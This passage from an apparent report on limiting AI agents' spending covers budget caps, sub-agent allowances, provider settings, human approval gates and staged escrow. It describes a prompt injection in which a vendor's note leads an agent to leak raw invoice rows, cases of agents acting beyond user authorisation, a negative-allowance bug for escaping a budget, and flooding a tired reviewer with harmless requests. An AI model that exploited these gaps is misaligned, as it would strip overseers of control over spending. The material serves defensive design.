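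Spending limits differ in how they reset. *AESP* measures its daily and weekly limits over the past 24 hours and the past seven days, but its monthly limit follows the calendar. With a calendar limit of $500 a month, an agent can spend $500 just before midnight on the last day and another $500 just after. A runaway agent that has reached its limit can also resume on the first of the month if nobody has shut it down. *AESP* also warns that when payments are allowed only during certain hours, an agent that has queued its payments can spend the whole day's remaining budget within seconds of the opening time.

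Rate limits, which restrict requests or tokens per minute, are a poor substitute for a cap on total spending. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 new input tokens and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute. That comes to $8 a minute at list prices, so an agent working at that rate would spend $500 in just over an hour. On the highest standard tier, it would spend that much in about eight minutes. Anthropic sets these limits to manage its own capacity and prevent abuse, so they don't reflect what a particular job is worth.

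A limit also depends on how rules combine. In *AESP*, a payment goes ahead if any active policy permits it, so a company that adds a $150 limit but forgets to remove an old policy allowing $1,000 still has a $1,000 limit. *AESP* also counts each currency separately, so a $500 limit would allow $500 in each of two digital currencies, or $1,000 in total.

### Several resources at once

*Agent Contracts* puts these limits into a common form. A contract lists the resources an agent may use, such as tokens, calls to outside software, computing time and dollars. Each resource i has a budget bᵢ, and cᵢ(t) is the amount the agent has used by time t. The agent stays within its contract as long as

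cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i.

An agent must stay within every limit, so one that has used half its tokens but all its machine time has to stop. The framework summarises usage as one number, the highest share used of any resource or of the time allowed, so a company could ask for a warning at 80 per cent without watching each resource separately.

For the archive job, the company might allow $280 of tokens, 50 machine-hours (worth $100) and $120 of purchases. These budgets total $500 but are stricter than a single $500 limit. Suppose the text turns out to be clean but the machines run slowly, and the agent needs $140 of tokens and $110 of machine time. With the $120 of purchases, the whole job would cost $370, but the agent has to stop when its machine-hours run out. Separate budgets catch a problem with one resource early, but they also stop jobs unnecessarily when the company guesses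 the mix wrong.

The paper's definitions are also slightly inconsistent at the boundary, an easy mistake to copy into real software. Using exactly the full budget satisfies the condition above, but elsewhere the paper treats a contract as violated once use reaches the budget. Under the second rule, buying the $120 register with a $120 purchase budget would end the run.

*Agent Contracts* found that, at the time of writing, eight widely used agent frameworks could all limit the number of steps, but none offered a budget in money. A step limit eventually stops a loop, but it only loosely limits the cost because token use varies so much from run to run.

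### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When an agent hands work to sub-agents, the limit has to cover all of them together. *Agent Contracts* calls this conservation. For each resource, the amounts that all the agents use must not add up to more than the total budget B:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

The parent agent gives its sub-agents allowances that add up to no more than its own. It can divide the money equally, weight the shares by the expected difficulty of each part, or let the sub-agents request what they need, up to a cap. The paper suggests holding back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and surprises. If the archive agent has $500, keeps $50 in reserve and splits the rest equally among ten sub-agents, each gets $45. A sub-agent that finishes its documents for $25 returns $20 to a shared pool, which another sub-agent with worse scans can draw on.

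*Agent Contracts* reports no violations of conservation in 50 trials, meaning that the sub-agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. But in the same trials, the sub-agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, which is 40 per cent over. If all its siblings had done the same, a reserve of 15 per cent would not have covered the excess. The allowances only guarantee that total use stays within the budget if each sub-agent's own limit holds, which again requires reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use.

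*Concordat*'s subtraction rule keeps the sum right without a separate check, because once a parent with $500 has given $50 to a sub-agent, it has only $450 left to give or spend. A sub-agent also can't have an unlimited amount of anything that is limited for its parent. The early fault with negative allowances let a parent get around its limit. A parent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$400 and end up with $500. In the same version, the programs that run the agents kept going after the dollar budget had run out. The next release fixed both faults.

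*Concordat* counts tokens and tool calls itself, but by design it has no information on model prices, so the surrounding application has to report every dollar spent. If a developer forgets to do this for one model, the agent's use of that model never counts against the dollar budget.

*Bounded Agents* has a similar-sounding rule that a sub-agent's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's. By itself, that rule would let a parent with $50 create ten sub-agents with $50 each. Capping their total requires a separate rule, such as the one in *AESP*, which reserves each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts every payment a sub-agent makes from the parent's balance.

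### Ten sub-agents and one balance

Sub-agents can also share a single balance. They can then overspend it if the meter checks new requests before deducting the purchases it has already approved. For example, suppose $50 is left when ten sub-agents each request a $40 purchase at the same moment. The meter checks the first request against the $50 and approves it. Before deducting the $40, it checks the second request against the same $50 and approves that too. If all ten requests pass this way, the sub-agents spend $400.

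Each check was correct when the meter made it, but the meter checked the balance and deducted the amount in separate steps, so another request could arrive in between. An atomic reservation fixes this by doing both in one step that nothing can interrupt. Once the first sub-agent reserves $40, only $10 is left, and the meter refuses the other nine. *AESP* requires its budget check to work this way.

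Splitting the $50 into separate allowances would also have prevented the overspend, but each of the ten sub-agents would have had only $5, too little for a $40 purchase. An atomic shared balance would have allowed one such purchase.

Large providers find atomic checks difficult because many machines in different places handle their requests. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* says that each of its gateways keeps its own count, and that simultaneous requests can cause a small temporary overrun because the final token use is known only after the response. Whether the overrun stays small depends on the number of agents. If a meter blocks new requests at the limit but lets current ones finish, the overrun can reach the number of calls in progress multiplied by the most that each can cost. Ten calls of up to 50 cents each could exceed the limit by $5, while a thousand sub-agents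 making the same calls could exceed it by $500, which would bring spending to twice the archive budget. This is the best reason to limit parallel jobs as well as total spending.

Providers' own limits on parallel work are too generous for this purpose. On its lowest tier, Anthropic lets an organisation queue up to 200,000 requests for batch processing. Describing one clean archive document costs 1.4 cents at list prices, so a full queue of these requests would cost $2,800.

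### Wrong spending within the limit

A meter can do all this correctly and still let the company waste its money. Suppose the archive agent buys a register of French companies for $120 when the suppliers are German. The amount is right, the seller is on the list and the balance is sufficient, but none of this shows that the purchase is useless. Fireblocks similarly notes that a funded account pays whatever the merchant asks unless a rule forbids it.

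*Bounded Agents* states that its checks don't establish whether a permitted action is the right one. They go further than an amount limit by comparing each action with a purpose that someone declared at the start. In tests where the researcher inserted harmful tool calls into an agent's run, this comparison cut the share of manipulation attacks that got through from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Most of those attacks weren't purchases, though, and a declared purpose such as "buy a company register" would fit the French register just as well as the German one.

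A total limit stops a series of small purchases only after the money is gone. Fifty search subscriptions at $10 each look modest individually, but together they use the whole $500 and leave the archive without an index. A limit on the number of purchases, or a low daily total, would bring the pattern to someone's attention sooner.

Commitments that fall due later are probably the hardest case, because the meter records only what the agent pays today. If the agent takes out a subscription at $20 a month with a minimum term of a year, the meter records $20 but the company owes $240. The meter records nothing for a free trial that later turns into a paid plan. It could reserve the whole $240 when the agent signs up, but it would need the subscription's terms, which a $20 card payment doesn't include. Taking away the agent's authority afterwards doesn't cancel the debt. *AESP* lets the principal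 freeze an agent at any time, which stops new signatures but can't recall payments already signed or money already in escrow.

Rented machines and stored files create the same sort of obligation. They keep costing money after the agent has finished or a limit has stopped it, until someone shuts down the machines and deletes the files.

### Which provider settings actually stop spending?

The main cloud and model companies use words like "budget", "limit" and "cap" for settings that do quite different things. As of late 2026, the position is roughly this:

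| Provider | Sends alerts only | Stops spending | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spend alerts | Hard limit for an organisation or project | Slight overrun |
| Anthropic | None needed for the cap | Tier cap, plus limits the customer sets | Some agent use escapes the default workspace's limit |
| Google Cloud | Alerts-only budgets | Spend cap on one service in one project | Covers four services |
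| AWS | Ordinary budget alerts | Project spend limit | Open to a limited group of customers |
| Microsoft Azure | Cost budgets | Token quotas | No dollar limit on OpenAI models |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both alerts and hard limits. After an alert, requests continue as normal. After a hard limit is reached, OpenAI answers further requests with an error, though a little extra use can get through while the change spreads across its systems. Customers have to switch enforcement on. OpenAI's wording has varied, so the current version is worth checking. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI settings page under which requests above a project's monthly amount would be rejected. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a version in which the budget was only a soft threshold and requests would continue.

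Anthropic stops requests when an organisation reaches the monthly cap for its tier, which is $500 on the lowest and $200,000 on the highest standard tier. Customers can set a lower limit of their own, and further limits for workspaces, which are divisions of an account. The workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's. This would break the conservation rule if they were the only limits, but the organisation's limit always applies too. A limit on the default workspace might not count or stop sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, but the organisation's limit does cover them.

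Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a newer setting that blocks further use of a service once estimated costs pass the budget. It works for four services, including the Gemini API, and each cap covers one service in one project. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer still pays for any machines and storage kept running. Google bills any overrun as normal and suggests setting the cap slightly below the true maximum. A manager who lifts the cap to let an agent finish should also raise the amount, or the cap won't trigger again until the next month.

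Google's older budgets only send alerts, and they track actual costs, which can take more than 24 hours to appear. Such an alert could come too late to stop an agent like the ledger agent, which did its damage in under an hour.

AWS's ordinary budget alerts can also arrive after the charge. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* tells customers of Bedrock, its model service, to add their own enforcement step if they want a hard limit. AWS now also offers a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project and stops everything in it. The rollout is gradual and covers only new customers, according to Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026).

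This limit stops everything in the project along with the agent, and if nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. The limit is also hard to use in an emergency. AWS won't accept an amount below its own conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, so a customer with many machines running has to stop some of them before setting a low limit. Optional controls take effect earlier, for example by blocking new machines about seven days before the project would reach its limit. They rely on a forecast measured in days, so they are probably little help against a run that spends a month's money in an afternoon.

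In December 2026 AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. The gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model, and companies can choose between an alert and an automatic stop (Goldstuck, *AWS re:Invent*). It is in gated preview, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026), so most customers can't use it yet.

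According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure service has no hard spending limit for OpenAI's models. Its cost budgets only send alerts, and customers who want them to stop anything have to build the automation themselves. Microsoft also offers token quotas that reject requests, but these don't set a fixed dollar limit because input and output tokens have different prices. At the archive's prices, 10 million tokens cost $80 if all are input and $400 if all are output. Microsoft says it is working on budgets in dollars.

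The dollar limits at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS apply per month, not per task. A company that wants to give the archive job exactly $500 can set up a separate project for it, but if the job continues into a second month, it gets another $500. Each provider also meters only its own charges. If the agent buys tokens from Anthropic, rents machines from AWS and pays for the register by card, the company has to either set three limits and decide in advance how to divide the money, or route all three kinds of spending through its own meter.

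## How does an approval gate work, and do people catch bad requests?

An approval gate can stop a purchase that is affordable but wrong, such as the French register that a meter would let through. This works only if the approver looks closely, and experiments so far suggest that people often don't.

### From proposal to payment

Stripe launched an approval gate for agents' purchases in April 2026, as part of its Link wallet. Suppose the archive company uses it to buy the register. The agent submits the amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters, the minimum given in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. The purchase then waits for the manager's decision, provided that the agent has no other way to pay, which a hard limit also requires. Link shows the request to the manager on its website or in its app, and the agent keeps checking for an answer. If the manager approves, Link issues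 a single-use card number, and the agent completes the purchase. If the manager refuses, the agent gets no card number and has to submit a new request to try again.

An approval should cover only the action that the approver saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking again if the details change after the review, so that an agent can't get approval for one action and carry out another. Stripe applies this to prices. Some shops show the tax only once they have the card details, so a register approved at $120 might turn out to cost $129. The agent must then ask the manager to approve the new total, and if the increase fails, the original approval still covers $120. Stripe can also restrict the payment to one currency and one merchant, but those restrictions alone wouldn't keep the agent from buying the wrong register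 if the seller charges $120 for each country's version.

### What triggers the gate

The simplest rule is to ask about every purchase. Meta's assistant Muse, which pays through Link, asks the consumer to approve the total each time, according to Stripe. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that Claude Duet, Anthropic's app for small businesses, works the same way.

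That is manageable for someone whose agent buys a few things a week, but agents may soon buy much more. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports Stripe's figure that agents' purchases through Link grew 38-fold in a month. Stripe did not publish the number of purchases, so the growth may have started from very few.

Stripe had said at the launch that it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval. Another of its products, Stripe Projects, already had a default cap of $100 a month for each provider, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026). By October, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertised a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget, though Exame that month described the budget option as a future feature. Late in October,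 Stripe began letting selected users in the United States deposit money in advance for purchases by the shopping agent Instinct, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*. Users who make a deposit decide once how much to put at risk instead of approving many small purchases.

Businesses can be more selective about which actions need approval. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that pause an action only when the amount passes a threshold, an agent rather than an employee started it, or too many requests arrive in a given time. The last condition would suit a case like the ledger agent's, where each call was cheap by itself. By default, Stripe requires approval for an agent's outbound payments, transfers, payouts, refunds, currency conversions and subscription cancellations. Nobody can approve their own request. A company can also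 require approval for changes to the rules themselves, so that nobody can avoid approval by changing the rules alone.

### What the approver sees

Much of what the manager reads in the request for the register is the agent's own explanation. For card purchases, the agent also supplies the seller's name and web address, but for two other payment types Link identifies the seller. If the agent has mistaken the French register for a German one, it will describe the register as German, and a manager who relies on that description will make the same mistake.

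Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the action's details from a separate record of what the agent has done. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check in its coding agent, Claude Code, similarly ignores everything the agent writes about its actions, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Human approvers probably need the agent's explanation, because otherwise they would have to work out the purpose of each purchase. But the screen should separate that explanation from facts that come from the seller or the meter.

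### When nobody answers

A Link request expires if the customer hasn't answered within 30 minutes, though by default the agent stops checking for an answer after ten. Under Stripe's rules for businesses, a request stays open for 14 days. In both cases silence counts as a refusal, which protects the money but can easily block a purchase the person would have approved. Similarly, when Anthropic's Claude Code runs with no person available to ask, the process ends after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

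A longer window can cost money. If the archive agent asks for the register at six in the evening and the manager answers at nine the next morning, five idle machines at $2 an hour each will have cost $150, which is more than the price of the register. The agent should shut down the machines or, better still, carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can index the files by date and subject overnight and add the supplier names later.

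Requests can also go unanswered because reviewers aren't notified. Stripe lets a company name reviewers individually or by role, but emails only those named individually. If a company assigns the job to "all administrators", each of them may wait for someone else to check for requests.

### One action or a whole plan

The archive agent could submit one plan at the start instead of making three to nine separate requests. The plan might be to sample the files, rent up to five machines, buy the register, spend no more than $500, and check with the approver again if most of the scans are poor.

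A plan lets the manager compare the purchase with its purpose and learn that the job might cost $900 before the company spends anything. But the agent writes the plan before it opens the files, so some of its assumptions may be wrong. The approval therefore has to lapse if an important assumption turns out to be wrong, and someone has to decide in advance which assumptions are important. A plan also needs a hard limit, because approval alone doesn't stop the agent from departing from what it proposed.

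### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a request is bad, q the chance that the approver catches a bad one, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of the review and the delay. A review pays for itself when

p × q × L > c.

Suppose one request in a hundred is bad and each review costs $5, or about five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. If the approver catches 90 per cent of bad requests, reviewing is worthwhile when the loss from a bad request would exceed about $556. If the approver catches only 13.6 per cent, a rate taken from an Anthropic experiment, the loss has to exceed about $3,676.

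The register costs $120, so if one request in a hundred is bad, a $5 review isn't worth it even with the better approver. The review is worth its cost only if the chance of a wrong purchase is above 4.6 per cent with the better approver, or above 31 per cent with the worse one. Reviewing an extension request is easier to justify. If a third of the runs that ask for another $100 are going to fail anyway, the approver only needs to catch 15 per cent of those failing runs to cover the $5 cost.

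The rule leaves out the good requests that an approver refuses. Without them it gives absurd results, because someone who refuses everything catches every bad request and so has a perfect q. Let f be the share of good requests that the approver refuses and V the cost of each such refusal. The condition then becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V.

If the approver wrongly refuses 3 per cent of good requests and each refusal costs $50 in lost work, the break-even loss for the worse approver rises from $3,676 to about $4,770. When refusals are expensive, as with a job due on Friday, this second cost can easily exceed the first.

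### How often people catch a bad command

The 13.6 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was replacing most of those requests with an automated check called auto mode. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly and that the automated check does better.

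Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they catch dangerous commands, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if one command in a hundred were dangerous.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (14 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

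The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding human review as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as a session went on. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. At a 5 per cent detection rate, the break-even loss in the example above is $10,000.

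Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this experiment. In an earlier evaluation, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. Anthropic said this could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

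Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

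Many Claude Code users had turned off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 62 per cent had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some users will have had good reasons, including the extra work that Anthropic says teams get done without prompts. But users will turn prompts off if they find them annoying enough, and the gate then can't catch bad requests.

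### From commands to payments

These rates probably don't transfer to payments. A payment request shows the price and the seller in plain language, whereas a dangerous command may look like any other line of code to someone reading quickly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, while a person who approves a bad payment usually loses their own money or their employer's. Both differences suggest that people would catch a larger share of bad payments than of bad commands.

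On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a bad purchase often looks fine. A request to buy a $120 company register would alarm the manager only if they remembered where the suppliers are based.

The effect of repetition should carry over to purchases, since it depends little on what is being requested. Someone who has approved fifty harmless purchases in a row expects the next one to be harmless too. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same habit with consent dialogs.

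The automated check's 89 per cent figure is harder to apply to payments. Auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A payment sends money outside the company and can be hard to reverse, even when it is what the manager wanted. A check on payments would have to judge whether the purchase is useful. In Ramp Labs' test, models judging whether an agent should get more budget mostly did no better than chance.

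### Four approval screens

If people miss bad requests partly because the prompt shows them too little, a better screen should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge twelve requests from an agent, six good and six bad, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

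Many of the bad requests looked harmless by themselves. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request is bad only because of what the agent did several steps earlier.

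The simplest screen gave only a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but put the combined effect into one statement, linked to the steps that supported it. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor, but did not label this a violation.

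| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it into a ledger may have helped further, but 20 people per screen were too few to be sure. After adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with the ledger than with the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. The ledger didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

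Better screens also took more effort to use. With the ledger, volunteers spent about twice as long on each decision as they did with the short description, rated the work as considerably more demanding, and refused more good requests.

Those extra refusals matter a great deal when bad requests are rare. Half the requests in the study were bad, but in ordinary use it might be one in a hundred. If people using the ledger kept the same error rates, about 19 in 20 of their refusals would then be of good requests. In practice, they would probably refuse less often and catch fewer bad requests, because people who rarely see a bad request come to expect good ones.

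That may be one reason the volunteers with the barest screen still caught 45 per cent of bad requests, while Anthropic's testers caught under 14 per cent. The volunteers only had to review requests, and half of them were bad. The testers were trying to finish a coding task and met one bad request among many good ones. An approver at work is usually in a situation closer to the testers'.

### A reviewer who gets tired

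If attention runs out, asking for more reviews can let more bad actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. In symbols, reliability after ℓ requests is

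r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. A language model scored each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer saw only those above a threshold. Dangerous actions go unreviewed when the threshold is high, and reach a reviewer too tired to notice them when it is low.

| Requests before tiring | Best share to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when reviewing everything |
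|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the curve to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, which supports the idea that reviewers tire, but their detection rate started at about 17 per cent, not 100. For reviewers like them, cutting the number of requests could raise detection from 5 per cent to 17 at most.

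An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Suppose a hostile website gets an agent to make 50 harmless requests before a harmful one, and the gate sends 88 per cent of the harmless ones to a reviewer who starts to tire after 25. The harmful request is the 45th the reviewer sees, 20 past the point where fatigue sets in, and has a 40 per cent chance of getting through. If the gate sends only 26 per cent of harmless requests, the attacker needs roughly 100 to start tiring the reviewer.

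Reviewers may also disagree about which requests are bad. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewer roles. The "pragmatic" reviewer judged 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real managers might agree more or less. A company with several approvers should probably write down what they are meant to refuse, or approval will depend on who is on duty.

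### Requests worth reading

An approval is informative only if the approver would have refused a bad request. Suppose again that one request in a hundred is bad. If approvers let through 97 per cent of good requests and 86 per cent of bad ones, roughly as in Anthropic's data, the reviews barely reduce the share of bad requests, from 1 per cent of those submitted to 0.9 per cent of those approved. At the ledger's error rates, the share falls to about 0.3 per cent.

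Asking less often is the easiest improvement. Nine requests from one archive agent are no burden, but a manager with forty such agents could get 360. The gate should be reserved for requests where a mistake is fairly likely or expensive, such as a new seller, a subscription with a minimum term, or an extension after the agent has used up its budget. A hard limit can cover the other, smaller purchases. Some owners will still want to see every request. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes Kubrio, a children's education platform whose founder is its only employee. He plans to let an agent pay contractors and creators, with human approval for every payment. This may work while payments are few, but he has nobody to share the reviews with if their number grows.

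Software can also do part of the sorting. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their ledger as an automatic gate that blocked any action it classified as a violation or could not assess. For one agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the monitor had access to only part of what the agent did, the share of harmless tasks completed dropped to about 77 per cent, because the gate blocked many actions that the monitor could not assess. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what information is missing.

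People seem to review plans more carefully than single steps. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. The rejections mean that users read the plans and had opinions about them, but they don't prove that users caught more mistakes, since rejecting a plan may just be the way to ask for a change. Refusing at the planning stage also wastes the least money, because the agent hasn't spent it yet.

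The approval screen should show the consequences of approving a request, including later costs. For the register, it could show a French flag beside the product name, that most of the suppliers sampled so far have German addresses, and that $180 of the $500 has already been spent. For a $20-a-month subscription with a one-year minimum, it should show $240. A running total would also reveal a series of small purchases, like the fifty search subscriptions.

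The approval screen should also show earlier refusals. If an approver catches 76 per cent of bad requests and judges each submission independently, an agent that submits the same bad request three times has a better than even chance of getting it approved.

None of the published rates will match a particular company's approvers, but the company can measure its own. As Anthropic's vendor did, it can occasionally insert a bad request that can't go through, then count how many its approvers refuse. At one a week, collecting fifty would take nearly a year, so a small company will have only a rough estimate of its q for a long time.

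## How can money or compute be released in stages?

An approver who grants the archive agent $900 all at once may have no further say until the money is spent. Under staged release, a holder keeps most of the $900 and releases each part only after a delivery, a passed test or a progress report. This is a form of escrow, although ordinary escrow solves a slightly different problem.

When a buyer and a seller don't trust each other, a neutral third party can hold the buyer's money in escrow until the seller delivers. The seller can then start work knowing that the money exists, and if there is a dispute, either side can go to court. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain payments between agents, argues that ordinary escrow fails for agents because nobody can sue one, so it would hold the money in a smart contract instead. A wronged buyer can often sue the company behind the agent,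 which weakens the argument, but a lawsuit over a $120 dataset would cost far more than the dataset.

When a company funds its own agent in stages, the arrangement only has to protect the company from the agent, because there is no seller to reassure.

### Card holds and single-use cards

When a hotel takes a guest's card at check-in, the bank usually sets some money aside. The hotel later collects ("captures") the money, or the hold lapses. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, adapt this process to agents' purchases, using digital currency and an escrow contract. All three work for XDC AI, which would operate the system, and they have not yet measured it in use.

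The seller's reservation and the buyer's money are held in separate systems, each with its own clock. If the timing is wrong, an airline could issue a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines. For example, the airline might have to issue the ticket by about 17:54, the buyer could reclaim the money from 17:59, and the airline would release the seat at 18:00. The five minutes between the first two deadlines give the payment time to go through. If it still arrives too late, the buyer gets the money back and the operator pays the airline from its own funds.

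A hold protects the buyer from a seller who doesn't deliver, and the seller from a buyer who doesn't pay. It does little to protect the buyer from an agent that makes unwanted purchases. If the archive agent orders the French register and the seller delivers it, the seller gets paid whether or not the buyer wanted it.

A single-use card, like the one Stripe's wallet issues after an approval, protects the principal because the agent can't use it for a second purchase. But the card doesn't hold the money back until delivery, so by itself it doesn't protect against a seller who sends nothing.

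### Funds locked in software

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. It has three parties: a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who judges it. If the archive company hired another firm's agent for $500, the job would go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the price, and the company pays $500 into the contract.
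2. The firm's agent builds the index and submits it.
3. The evaluator accepts the index, and the contract pays the firm, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the company.
4. If the evaluator hasn't decided by a set date, anyone can trigger the refund.

The company can't withdraw the money on its own once it has paid, which protects the firm after it starts work. But a firm that delivers on time still gets nothing if the evaluator fails to act before the deadline. The draft also lets the client act as evaluator, so the company could inspect the finished index, say nothing and collect its refund. The firm would have no appeal within the system.

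The payment software company AGIRAILS instead treats silence as approval. According to its *Multi-Agent Budget Coordination*, the buyer can release the money at any time after delivery, and the seller can collect it once a dispute window has passed. The default window is two days, but the sample code sets it to one hour. A company that copied the code would pay for a bad dataset delivered at noon unless someone objected by one o'clock.

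The Ethereum draft requires the client to state the expected price when paying, so that the provider can't raise it at the last moment. The draft's sample code omits this check.

Escrow of this kind is already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which every job goes through one escrow contract. The contract pays the provider after deducting fees for the platform and the evaluator, and refunds the client if the job fails or expires. A fault in the contract could affect every job at once.

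The Ethereum draft *ERC-8183* currently covers one payment for one delivery, so a company that wanted to pay in three instalments would have to set up three jobs. A commenter in the draft's discussion thread asks for support for jobs in two linked phases.

| Arrangement | What releases the money | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Card hold | The seller's delivery | Buyer and seller, from each other |
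| Single-use card | The approved purchase | The principal, from further purchases by the agent |
| Software escrow | The evaluator's decision | Buyer and seller, from each other |
| Instalments | A passed check | The principal, from the agent |

### Three instalments for the archive

Suppose the holder releases $300, then $200, then $400, with a check before the second and third instalments. A runaway run spends whatever it receives, and each check stops it with probability r, independently of the other. The run always gets the first $300. It gets the next $200 if the first check misses it, which has probability 1 − r, and the last $400 if both checks miss it. The expected loss is therefore

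300 + 200(1 − r) + 400(1 − r)².

If each check catches half of runaway runs (r = 0.5), the loss is $300 + $100 + $100, or $500, compared with $900 under a single cap. The loss is $324 if each check catches nine in ten and $716 if each catches one in five.

Smaller instalments look attractive because no check can prevent the loss of the first $300. With nine instalments of $100 and the same r of 0.5, the expected loss is only about $200.

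But each check may stop a sound run, and expensive runs are the most likely to be stopped this way because they must pass the most checks. A job with clean files costs $300 and finishes before the first check. A job with some scans must pass one check, and one with mostly poor scans must pass two. If each check wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound runs, again independently, about 10 per cent of the sound runs on mostly poor scans will stop early. With nine instalments, those runs must pass eight checks, and 34 per cent will stop early.

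When a run must pass two checks, the share of good runs that get through depends on whether the checks stop the same ones. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each pass 98 per cent of good runs. Together they pass 98 per cent if both stop the same good runs, but only 96 per cent if they stop different ones. A company therefore can't work out the combined rate from the two separate rates.

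Ruan and colleagues instead set one allowance for false stops over the whole run and search for the best way to divide it among the checks. They tested this on small models, using a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models can't access. In a crafting game, with an allowance of 10 per cent, the best division saved 60 per cent of one model's tokens. Using the whole allowance at a single check saved 40 per cent, and dividing it equally saved 8 per cent. The archive company's checks should probably be strictest where the evidence is best, and lenient or absent elsewhere.

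### Measured error rates

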